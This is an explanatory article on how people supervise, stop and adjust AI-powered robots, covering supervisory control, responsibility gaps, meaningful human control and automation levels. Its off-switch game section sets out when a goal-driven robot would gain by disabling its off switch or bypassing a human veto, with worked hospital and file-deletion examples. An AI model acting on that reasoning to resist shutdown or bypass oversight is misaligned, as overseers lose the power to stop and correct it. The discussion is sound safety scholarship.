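# Human supervision of AI-powered robots and the ability to change what they do

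## What it means to supervise an AI-powered robot

An AI-powered robot is a machine that senses and moves in the physical world and uses a learned model to choose at least some of its actions. Self-driving taxis, some warehouse carts and many humanoids (robots shaped roughly like a person) qualify, but a factory arm that repeats one programmed weld does not. Supervising such a robot means watching it while it works by itself, stepping in when something goes wrong, and having some means of changing what it does afterwards. Many ethical codes and some laws call for people who can do these things. What this requires in practice depends on how the robot gets from sensing to moving and where in that process a person can act.

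### From sensing to movement

With most AI systems, a person provides the input and decides what to do with the output, as when someone types a query into a search engine and chooses among the results. An autonomous robot acts without a person in either role, as Doncieux, Chatila and colleagues point out in *Human-centered AI and robotics* (2022). Its sensors deliver a stream of data, such as camera images and distances from a laser scanner. Software uses the data to estimate what is nearby and where the robot is. A planning component then selects an action and sends commands directly to the motors. The robot's movement changes its surroundings, the sensors register the change, and the cycle repeats. Nobody approves the robot's actions unless its designers have included a step for approval.

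Each cycle of sensing and moving affects the next, so a small error can grow or make the robot swing back and forth around the position it should hold. The sensors are noisy and cover only part of the scene, and almost any movement can bring the robot into contact with someone, including people its sensors missed. A bad arm movement has a physical effect as soon as it happens, whereas a bad search result has no effect until somebody acts on it.

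In older robots, engineers write the planning step by hand. A rule might halve the speed when the scanner detects an object within a metre and cut the motors when the object is closer than 30 centimetres. A person can find and read this rule to learn how the robot behaves near people, and edit it to change that behaviour.

A vision-language-action model replaces much of this. It is a neural network that turns camera images and written or spoken instructions into robot movements, using millions or billions of numerical weights set by training. If the robot slows down near people, that tendency came from its training examples, and an engineer can't find it by reading the code, which contains only the arithmetic that applies the weights. The engineer has to run the robot and see what it does, which shows how it behaves in the situations tested but gives weaker grounds for confidence about others.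 Many designs keep hand-written limits on speed or force around the learned model, and engineers can still read those.

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, acknowledges in *Top 5 Trends* (2026) that AI in robots can produce results that are hard or impossible to explain, and links this problem to uncertainty about who is liable. Meanwhile, the models are moving into commercial work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer Galbot has built vision-language-action models for industrial settings. Developers have also begun to combine such models with "world models", which predict how the surroundings will change over a long task. Counterpoint, a market-research firm, expects the combination to make up for the earlier models' weakness in handling physics, but gives no test results.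 Even if Counterpoint is right, a more capable network would be no easier to interpret.

### The people around a robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. The pharmacist who loads it and picks a ward on its screen is the operator, a person who gives a robot commands or controls it while it works. A technician on another floor monitors the positions and camera views of several such robots. The technician is the supervisor, the person responsible for watching robots that work by themselves and for stepping in when needed (European machinery law has its own definition). A visitor on crutches who meets the robot at a corner is a bystander, someone near a robot who neither uses nor supervises it and has usually not agreed to its presence.

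People move between these roles. The pharmacist becomes a bystander when another ward's robot comes down the corridor on the way to lunch. In a small clinic, one nurse may be both operator and supervisor. The separation matters most when knowledge and risk fall to different people. The robot may knock over the visitor, who knows least about how to stop it, while the technician who knows how can see the corner only through a camera.

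The technician should have three distinct powers. The first is to monitor the robot, for instance to see that it has been standing in front of a lift for four minutes, and preferably why. The second is to intervene during a task by stopping the robot, redirecting it or taking it over. The third is to change its future behaviour, for instance by marking that lift as out of bounds during visiting hours or by asking the manufacturer to retrain the model. A robot is adjustable if authorised people can change its behaviour, whether during a task or for the future.

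A robot can have any one of these powers without the others. If it has a camera feed but no stop command, the technician can watch an accident happen but can't stop the robot. If it has a red button on its casing, the visitor can stop it, but people downstairs may not notice. Even with both, the robot may block the same lift again tomorrow. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) notes in passing that people need more than emergency stops to guide robots towards better performance.

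Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did much to found the study of the subject, divides the supervisor's work more finely. His 2021 account, summarised in the unsigned notes *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2026), has five steps in chronological order: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring and intervening share their names with powers described above. The other three steps concern what the robot will do later, since planning and teaching settle the next task and learning draws on the last one. By this count, most of a supervisor's job is done when the robot is not moving.

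How hard it is to change future behaviour depends on the kind of robot. An engineer can edit a hand-written rule, but changing what a learned model does may take new training examples, a different instruction or an added limit outside the model. The robot then needs fresh tests, because retraining for one situation can change behaviour in others. When nobody can adjust the robot, people have to adapt to it. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck, leaving its owner to work out the cause and then rearrange the furniture or use the machine differently. They want robots to learn from such failures, so that the machine adapts instead of the person. A robot that learns on the job would also drift away from the version its makers tested, and its supervisor would have to keep track of those changes.

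### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Policy documents usually describe supervision by where the human stands relative to the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and moving. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of appointed experts, name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to secure proper oversight.

A human in the loop approves each action before the robot carries it out. If the hospital robot halted at every door until the technician pressed a key, the technician would be in the loop. A human on the loop lets the robot proceed, watches, and can step in. A human in command decides whether and how the hospital uses the robot, including whether it may carry controlled drugs, whether it runs at night, and when to withdraw it. That person may be a hospital director who has never been in the control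 room.

The guidelines use these terms slightly differently. In the passage reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, "in the loop" means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle, which the experts concede is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". "On the loop" means that a human can intervene during the *design* of the system and monitor its operation. Read strictly, a company could meet that definition by shaping the robot's design and then watching it work, with no means of stopping it mid-task. In robotics the phrase normally implies a working stop or override, and this section uses it in that sense. The guidelines' "in command" covers the economic, social, legal and ethical effects of a system as well as the choice of when to use it.

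One robot can have people in more than one of these positions. The technician may be on the loop when the robot drives through corridors and in the loop when it unlocks the medicine drawer, while the director is in command throughout. So saying that a robot "has a human in the loop" explains little without specifying which actions this covers.

### Between remote control and full autonomy

Engineers reached a similar view, starting from machines that had no autonomy to supervise. After the Second World War, laboratories built mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements on the far side of a barrier. Sheridan (2016), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, traces the field from such continuously controlled devices, which handled nuclear waste, to robots that use AI under human supervision. In the older arrangement, called teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from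 a distance. Every motion comes from the operator, so the robot does nothing useful when the operator lets go.

Sheridan calls the next step supervisory control. A computer at the robot's end runs its own cycle of sensing and acting, while a human programs it from time to time and continually receives information from it. The arrangement is modeled on a human supervisor and a human subordinate. The supervisor gives a directive, and the subordinate works out the detailed movements and reports back with a summary. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how people and computers might share control of submersible vehicles and their manipulator arms in this way. The survey chapter *Relation to Other Fields* describes Sheridan's writings on telerobotics and supervisory control as perhaps the most influential in the field.

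Supervisory control commonly takes one of two forms. In one, the robot runs continuously while a person checks on it from time to time and changes its program when that seems necessary. In the other, the robot carries out an instruction, reports the result and waits for the next instruction. The pharmacist supervises the hospital robot in the second way, sending it to a ward and receiving a report when it makes the delivery. The technician's supervision is closer to the first.

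Supervisory control also changes the effect of a slow connection. Under teleoperation, the delay affects every response to what the operator sees. If the picture reaches the operator half a second late and the command takes another half second to return, a cart moving at one metre a second travels a metre before it responds to what the operator saw. Under supervisory control, the robot handles urgent reactions on board with negligible delay, and a slow link mainly slows assigning tasks and checking results. An emergency command from the supervisor still has to cross the link, so the robot has to handle the first moments of trouble on its own.

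Supervisors of modern robots can often help without taking over. In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives advice or answers a question while the robot keeps control of its movements. For example, a technician might confirm that a half-open door is safe to pass and leave the steering to the robot. If the technician steered the robot with a joystick instead, that would be teleoperation.

Li uses the term "supervised autonomy" for the range between teleoperation, where a human controls everything, and full autonomy, where the robot needs no intervention. Other researchers have divided this range into numbered levels of automation. At the lower end of Li's scheme, a person closely watches the robot do simple tasks. At the upper end, the robot is as reliable as an expert and consults human experts when it needs to. Such a robot doesn't need constant watching, but it has to detect when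 it is in difficulty, and a cart that mistakes a glass door for open space won't know to ask for help.

Li also argues that autonomy in real applications is always supervised, and more closely as the work becomes more dangerous. If this were literally true, no robot in real use could meet the article's own definition of full autonomy. The two claims are compatible if they apply to different periods of time. A robot might complete a whole shift without human intervention while its owners still review the results and decide whether to keep using it. The human would then be out of the loop during the task but still in command. Li bases the argument on the unreliability of complex machines and the scarcity of training data. The paper is a short review and reports no experiment comparing supervised robots with unsupervised ones.

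### Robots in use, and their errors

Nobody appears to publish a count of AI-powered robots, and the nearest figures cover wider or narrower groups. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to IFR (2026), and installed more than 600,000 that year. Shipments of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, rose 24% to almost 250,000. Of those, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, the category that includes the hospital cart. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) notes that most robots in use are still single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs. The 5 million figure therefore greatly overstates the number that run on learned models.

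Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and cite a projection by the Japanese firm Yano Research of around 82,000 for 2026. That projection now looks high. The market analysts at IDC (2026) put 2025 shipments at just over 18,000. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and forecast over 50,000 for the year, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gave 19,100 for the same half and a full-year forecast of 60,000. Counterpoint's newer count, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), is more than 38,000 for the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Makers would have to ship about 44,000 in the last quarter to reach 82,000, more than in the previous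 three quarters combined. A better guess for the year is somewhat above 50,000, which is still about twenty times the 2024 figure.

What these humanoids do matters as much for supervision as how many there are. Counterpoint estimates that entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data made up over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, with service and guidance at about 19%, manufacturing at 13% and warehousing at 5%. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, which is consistent with Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes much of the entertainment and performance work. DIGITIMES attributes the recent growth mainly to shops, theme parks and public venues, where most people within the robot's reach are bystanders.

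Such settings leave little room for error, and a success rate that sounds high can still produce many errors. Rachman and colleagues calculate that if a robot acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. At 99.9% it makes ten, and at 99.99% it makes one. Most of the hundred may be harmless, such as setting a cup down slightly off centre. But if a task takes 100 movements and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot completes the task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real errors are not independent, because one bad movement changes the starting point of the next, and a good robot may also recover from a mistake before it matters.

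Supervisors seldom approve every movement because robots move too often. A robot that makes 10,000 movements in 24 hours makes one every 8.6 seconds, so keeping a human in the loop for each one would take several people working full-time in shifts. A human on the loop, who steps in only when something goes wrong, would have less to do. If 100 of those movements were mistakes, there would be one about every 14 minutes. With ten robots, there would be one every 86 seconds, and the supervisor would have to spot them among 100,000 movements that mostly look alike.

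## Why supervision and adjustability are held to be ethical requirements

Supervising robots is expensive, especially when several people must approve every movement. Those who still consider it a moral duty give four main reasons. A robot's mistakes can be permanent, somebody has to answer for them, the people a robot affects should be able to appeal to a human being, and the robot may be pursuing the wrong goal. Some of these reasons support having a person watch the robot while it works, while others support having people who can change it later or who will answer for what it did.

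### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The plainest reason for giving somebody a stop command is that some of a robot's errors cannot be undone. A hospital robot that takes a wrong turn can go back, but if it knocks over a visitor on crutches, no later correction removes the injury. A person can deal with reversible errors by reviewing the robot's work at the end of the day, but has to stop the robot before it hits someone.

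Learning adds to the problem, because engineers can't remove every error in advance. A robot that learns by trial and error while in use has to try some actions that turn out badly. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) points out that the maker of such a machine must permit errors so that it can improve. A trained model can also fail in ways that its test results don't reveal. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that reliably separated wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) cites a network that labelled a school bus an ostrich after researchers altered a few pixels, a change that people looking at the picture did not notice.

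A human would catch both errors immediately, which is some reason to keep a person nearby. But these were still pictures, and nobody had to judge them quickly. If a cart moving at one metre a second is two metres from a visitor, the technician has two seconds to notice, decide and press stop, and may be looking at another robot's camera. The risk of irreversible harm therefore justifies live supervision only where a person can see the error coming and act in time. Elsewhere, that risk is a better argument for automatic limits on speed and force, or for keeping the robot out of the corridor.

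### Somebody to answer for the harm

Matthias's main concern was responsibility. We normally hold people responsible for what they control, and with machines we use the operating manual to decide who that is. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses the machine as described takes on responsibility for the results. In Matthias's example, if a candle's owner burns the house down while using it properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

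A learning machine upsets this division because no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, Aibo, that adjusts how it walks to save power. It learns that galloping uses less power, gallops through the apartment and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents had no reason to expect it. If nobody had enough control over the dog's behaviour, it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

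Later writers often cite the gap as a reason to keep people in control, but Matthias doubted this would work. A machine may have information that its operator lacks, as with radar-based flight control, or may handle too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, as with software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. In some cases, supervision would also defeat the machine's purpose. For example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no specialist would not be needed if an expert were there to supervise it. Matthias also thought society would not give up these machines and would therefore have to change its moral practices and laws.

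The robot dog is a less convincing case than it first appears. Sony's engineers might not foresee galloping, but they could foresee that a toy free to change its gait might pick a dangerous one, and they could cap its speed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue more generally that when a machine does harm, either it was an accident and nobody deserves blame, or somebody is indirectly to blame, as a driver too drunk to steer is to blame for a crash because he chose to drink. They conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, but they worry about a "control gap", in which a machine can cause harm but cannot recognise moral reasons and act on them. They list four ways to close it: making the machine a moral agent, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. On this view, human supervision is one of several remedies.

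*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage for a different reason: a machine cannot bear responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. That may be right for dilemmas in which every option is terrible, but it would not excuse an avoidable hazard such as a robot toy that gallops indoors.

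Even if philosophers can always find someone responsible in principle, responsibility can fail in practice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four ways this happens:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for an avoidable crash, because no individual could have predicted or prevented it.
- **Moral accountability:** a doctor who relied on an AI system cannot explain a diagnosis to the patient.
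- **Public accountability:** a government agency cannot account to citizens for a decision, because it depended on a private contractor's system.
- **Active responsibility:** engineers or managers don't regard preventing harm as part of their job.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that companies and bureaucracies produced such failures long before AI. They also explain that when people can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to make a system safe, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Insurance could pay the victims without any supervisor, but it would not provide the explanation or, by itself, the motive for care. A supervisor might provide both if they can really influence the robot. A technician who is on duty but can't stop the cart in time is only a convenient person to blame.

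### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what sort of control would make it fair to hold someone responsible. They start from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. They argue that being in the loop is not enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options needed to decide. Someone with real influence over the system may still misunderstand what it can do.

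They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which depends on what would happen if things were different. A thermometer tracks the temperature because the mercury would stand lower if the room were colder. The wolf classifier does not track wolves, since a husky in the snow would get the same label. A hospital might want its robot to give way to anyone who has trouble walking. A robot that gives way only when it detects crutches will do well in many tests, but because it tracks crutches rather than the hospital's reason, it will not give way to a patient who is leaning on the wall.

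Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. In their military example, the condition fails because these two kinds of understanding belong to different people. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The hospital would fail the condition in the same way if the manufacturer's engineers knew that the robot misses glass doors, but the technician who had agreed to answer for it did not.

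Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot as it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can have control from a distance and well in advance. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators. Changing the system's surroundings can also help. For example, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane.

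The tracking condition supports adjustability more directly. If the hospital's reasons change, for instance because it opens a ward for patients with dementia, the robot's behaviour has to change with them, so somebody must be able to change it. A robot that nobody can adjust meets the condition only as long as its makers' assumptions hold.

The theory is hard to apply because it leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them, so two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular robot meets it. Some researchers are trying to measure control directly. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports about partly automated cars with behavioural measures. Reports alone would not be enough, since a driver can feel in control of a car whose limits they misunderstand.

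### A human being to appeal to

Some critics of autonomous weapons would object to them even if they never made a mistake. Their argument, as Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise it, is deontological, meaning that it concerns duties and not only results, and it rests on human dignity. On this view, decisions that affect a person's life, body or property should belong to human beings, because someone facing a machine cannot appeal to a shared humanity. A human soldier may respond to that appeal, for example by holding fire on seeing that an enemy is wounded.

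The strength of this argument depends on what the robot decides. Few people would say that an automatic door insults them by closing. A robot that chose whether to restrain a confused patient would be much closer to the military case. The hospital cart is somewhere between the door and that robot. It makes no judgment about the visitor, but it may block the way of someone who never agreed to its presence and has only a machine to speak to.

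A more modest version of the argument requires that somebody owe the visitor an answer. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener develops this version from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the parents may still demand an answer from the driver, and that he would wrong them if he dismissed the death as bad luck. The driver is answerable because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. The answer need not be technically detailed. Sometimes it is enough to acknowledge what happened, explain what precautions one took, and apologise.

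Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users all helped put the vehicle on the road, and many of them may be answerable for the accident. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where Matthias saw a gap, and thinks the difficulty is how to handle it. To the parents, an abundance may feel much the same as a gap, because each person they ask can refer them to another. Appointing one human authority with a duty to reply would solve this practical problem without making the others any less responsible.

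Kiener says that this argument is an inference to the best explanation of what we owe people after an accident, not a conclusive proof. The argument also concerns what happens afterwards, when a hospital office with a telephone and the robot's records could give the visitor an answer the next morning. If the visitor needs help while the robot is still blocking the corridor, the hospital must also provide a way to immediately reach someone who has the power to move it.

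### A robot with the wrong objective

A robot may also competently pursue a bad goal, because people find it hard to write down everything they want. If a hospital rewards its robot only for fast deliveries, the robot may cut through a room where a doctor is giving a family bad news. Somebody then has to stop the robot and correct the goal. But a robot that calculates how best to make deliveries and treats that goal as settled has a reason to prevent this, since it can't deliver anything when it is switched off.

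Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot would have a reason to leave its switch alone. In their model, the robot is considering one action. Let U be the action's value to the human. The robot's aim is to maximise that value, but it does not know U and has only probabilities for what U might be. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities.
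- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. A faultless human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than the other two. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as either of theirs:

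E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the hospital robot is considering the short cut. With probability 0.8, the room is free and the short cut is worth +10. With probability 0.2, the robot would interrupt a private conversation, which is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, a technician who can see into the room allows the good trips and stops the bad ones, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

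Now suppose the technician judges wrongly with probability e in either case. The good trip goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e), and the bad one goes ahead with probability e, which contributes −4e. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. If the technician tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to ignore the veto.

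Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model someone who errs mainly when little is at stake. With one moderate setting of their formula (β = 10), the technician would stop 27% of the good trips but allow only 12% of the bad ones. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, still more than acting. At the other extreme, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

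The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain. If it were sure that the short cut was worth +10, waiting for a fallible technician would be worth only 10(1 − e), and it would gain by disabling the switch. It would make the same choice if it were sure but mistaken, which is when people most need the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a human who is not fully rational: the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

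The result also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely. Running code for the old system is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while running code for the new system is worth −5 on the old system and +5 on the new one.

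If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better, averaging 7/4, if the assistant runs the old-system code without asking, since that can do little damage, and waits only when it has the new-system code. So even a perfectly rational user may be better off with an assistant that sometimes bypasses them. Giving the user more information can also make the assistant's best policy less deferential.

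A robot with a laser scanner and a supervisor with a blurry camera view each have information the other lacks. The supervisor's veto is most useful when the robot can pass on what it has sensed. Garber and colleagues show that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision.

These theorems describe a robot that maximises a human's interests and is realistically uncertain about them. They don't predict what existing robots will do. A vision-language-action model trained to imitate examples need not calculate E[U] at all, so it may have no incentive to resist or seek a stop command. The game also ends once the human has decided. Stopping the robot outside the private room prevents one interruption, but the robot keeps the goal that led it there until somebody changes it. The possibility of a wrong objective is therefore a strong argument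 for adjustability as well as for a veto.

### Building ethics into the robot

If the problem is that robots don't respond to moral reasons, engineers could try to make them do so. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended this idea for weapons. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's account of his argument, an autonomous weapon might aim more accurately than a soldier and hold its fire more often, because its programmers need not give it any concern for its own survival. They add that Arkin lists "daunting problems" that engineers would have to solve before such a weapon could comply with the laws of war.

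Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, once wrote that robots cannot be ethical but later changed his mind. In *Ethical robots* (Robohub, 2013), he outlines a robot that contains a simulation of itself and its surroundings. The robot simulates several possible next actions and evaluates their consequences. It rules out the unsafe actions, and its ordinary controller chooses among the rest. Winfield proposes extending the design so that the robot also predicts which of its actions would minimise harm to a person nearby. It might then move to block someone about to walk into a hole. Winfield calls such a robot "minimally ethical" and concedes that it probably wouldn't satisfy a moral philosopher.

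This would be useful even in a closely supervised robot, because a simulation can work faster than a technician. But it can't protect a visitor whom the sensors have missed, and someone has to decide what counts as harm. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) shows that even for the rule "do no harm", designers must make the robot detect dangers, specify which kinds of harm count, and settle how far its responsibility extends. The rule also treats causing harm differently from allowing it. A surgeon who follows it strictly might refuse a risky operation that could save a patient's limb.

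*Agency and Architectural Limits* objects more broadly that systems built to optimise something cannot respond to norms at all. On this view, a norm has to halt the optimisation, but an optimiser treats it as one more factor to weigh. Winfield's filter avoids part of this objection because it removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. It still relies on a measure of harm that a person chose, perhaps wrongly, and anyone able to edit that measure could also reverse it.

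Hutler and colleagues hold that people remain responsible even when a robot has built-in ethics. They propose a "Partnership Principle", under which people may hand a task to a robot only if they reasonably believe that it won't violate their own moral and legal obligations. For example, a nurse who may not handle a patient roughly may not send a robot to do it. The principle requires the robot to have some ethics, and Hutler and colleagues would leave tasks that are too morally complex for it to trained people. Both requirements are reasonable, because an ethical filter reduces how often a supervisor has to act, but somebody must still find out when the filter fails and correct it.

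### When the robot is already safer than a person

A supervisor costs money, takes time to respond, and may stop a robot that was doing well. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise the possibility of a moral or even legal duty to replace human operators wherever machines protect people better, for instance by reducing road deaths. Whether autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers is an empirical question, but this objection to human supervision would apply to any robot that protected people better than a human operator does.

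In the off-switch game, suppose that a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −20, as in the hospital example, and that p is the probability that the robot's proposed action is good. Waiting for the human then beats acting when the human's error rate is below 20(1 − p) / (10p + 20(1 − p)). This limit falls as the robot gets better at proposing good actions, so the human must make fewer errors for waiting to remain the better choice.

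| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the last row, even a human who makes no errors adds only 0.2, so waiting is a mistake if the delay loses more than that. The original theorem leaves out this loss, and Garber and colleagues note that its main results hold only if asking the human loses nothing. Human supervisors also make errors, often more than 2% of the time when they are tired or have little to do.

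This is a good argument against asking a person to approve every action of a reliable robot, but a weaker one against other kinds of supervision. The robot could ask for approval only in doubtful cases, where a veto is worth more, provided it recognises them. A person who drives worse than the machine may still notice the particular errors it makes, as anyone would if it mistook a school bus for an ostrich. Being able to change the robot's future behaviour doesn't delay any single action. A robot that is safer on average can still have a bad habit, such as failing to notice wheelchairs, and its average safety is no reason to leave that habit uncorrected.

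### Control in the wrong hands

A robot that people can stop and adjust is useful to whoever is in charge of it, whatever their intentions. In the off-switch game, U is the value to one human, so harm to a bystander counts only if that human cares about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the same limitation in their theory. They describe a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander understands what it does, so it is under meaningful human control. They conclude that such control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

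*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a stricter view, in which a system must track normative reasons, those that justify an action, and not just its owner's motives. By this standard, the commander's weapon would not be under meaningful control. This makes "meaningful control" a more attractive ideal but harder to apply, since people would have to agree on what is right before they could say whether anyone was in control. It seems clearer to say that the commander controls the weapon and is guilty of a crime. The commander's control also makes it clear whom to prosecute.

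Prosecution requires someone able to hold the powerful to account. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. A stop button controlled by the owner does not protect people the owner is willing to harm. They need limits that the owner cannot remove and an authority that can overrule the owner. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars, which they say should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities rather than an individual driver's interpretation of them.

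## Deciding which tasks a person must supervise

A hospital that accepts the moral case for supervision must still decide which of its robot's tasks need a person. It can set rules in advance, such as requiring a nurse to approve every dose of morphine, but these only cover difficulties that somebody foresaw. It can also let the robot ask for help when it runs into difficulty, such as a lift that is out of order, though this only works if the robot detects the problem.

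### Stages and levels of automation

A hospital robot that dispenses a drug reads the patient's wristband, compares it with the prescription, decides whether to release the drug and opens the drawer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The hospital might automate the reading, the comparison and the drawer but leave the decision to a nurse. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank can't describe this mixture because it assigns one of ten levels to the whole task.

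To choose the levels, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider how automation affects the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the reliability of the automation and the risks of a bad decision. This order makes sense even for a machine that can injure people, because automating one function can change how well a person performs another. If the robot compares the wristband with the prescription and shows the nurse only a green tick, the nurse still makes the decision but may stop reading the prescription.

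Other schemes assign a single number to a whole machine. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the entire driving task. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, SAE's chart separates the levels that require human supervision from those that don't. At Level 3, however, a person must still be ready to take over when the system requests it.

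The level describes who does the driving, not how safely the car drives. A car at any level may have automatic emergency braking, and collision warnings don't affect its level. If a manufacturer gave its hospital robot a similar number, the hospital would know how staff and the robot divided the work, but would still have to find out how often the robot hits people.

Surgical robots have their own scale of autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, graded all the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* defines the levels as follows. At Level 1, the surgeon keeps complete control. A Level 2 robot can do parts of a task under supervision, and a Level 3 robot does a whole task while the surgeon watches and can intervene. A Level 4 robot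 performs complete procedures with minimal human intervention, and a Level 5 robot operates with no human involvement. Lee, Baker and colleagues placed 86% of the cleared robots at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3.

Researchers don't always agree on a machine's level. *Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery and robots that mill bone for implants at Level 4. In both cases, a surgeon sets the plan and supervises while the machine carries it out, which sounds more like Level 2 or 3 under the definitions above. The division into four functions explains the disagreement, because a single level can't show both that a surgeon chose the action and that the laser carries it out automatically.

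### Criteria for assigning supervision

A level describes how people and a machine share the work. To decide how they *should* share it, the hospital has to consider what could go wrong and what a supervisor could do about it. Let p be the probability that the robot makes a dangerous error during a task, H the harm if nobody intervenes, and s the probability that a supervisor notices the error and prevents the harm. Supervision then prevents, on average,

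p × s × H

per task. The hospital has to weigh this against the cost of the supervisor's time and any harm from needless stops.

Whether a person must supervise a task depends on how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. Some robots already take reversibility into account. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a robot asked for help in states it might not be able to undo.

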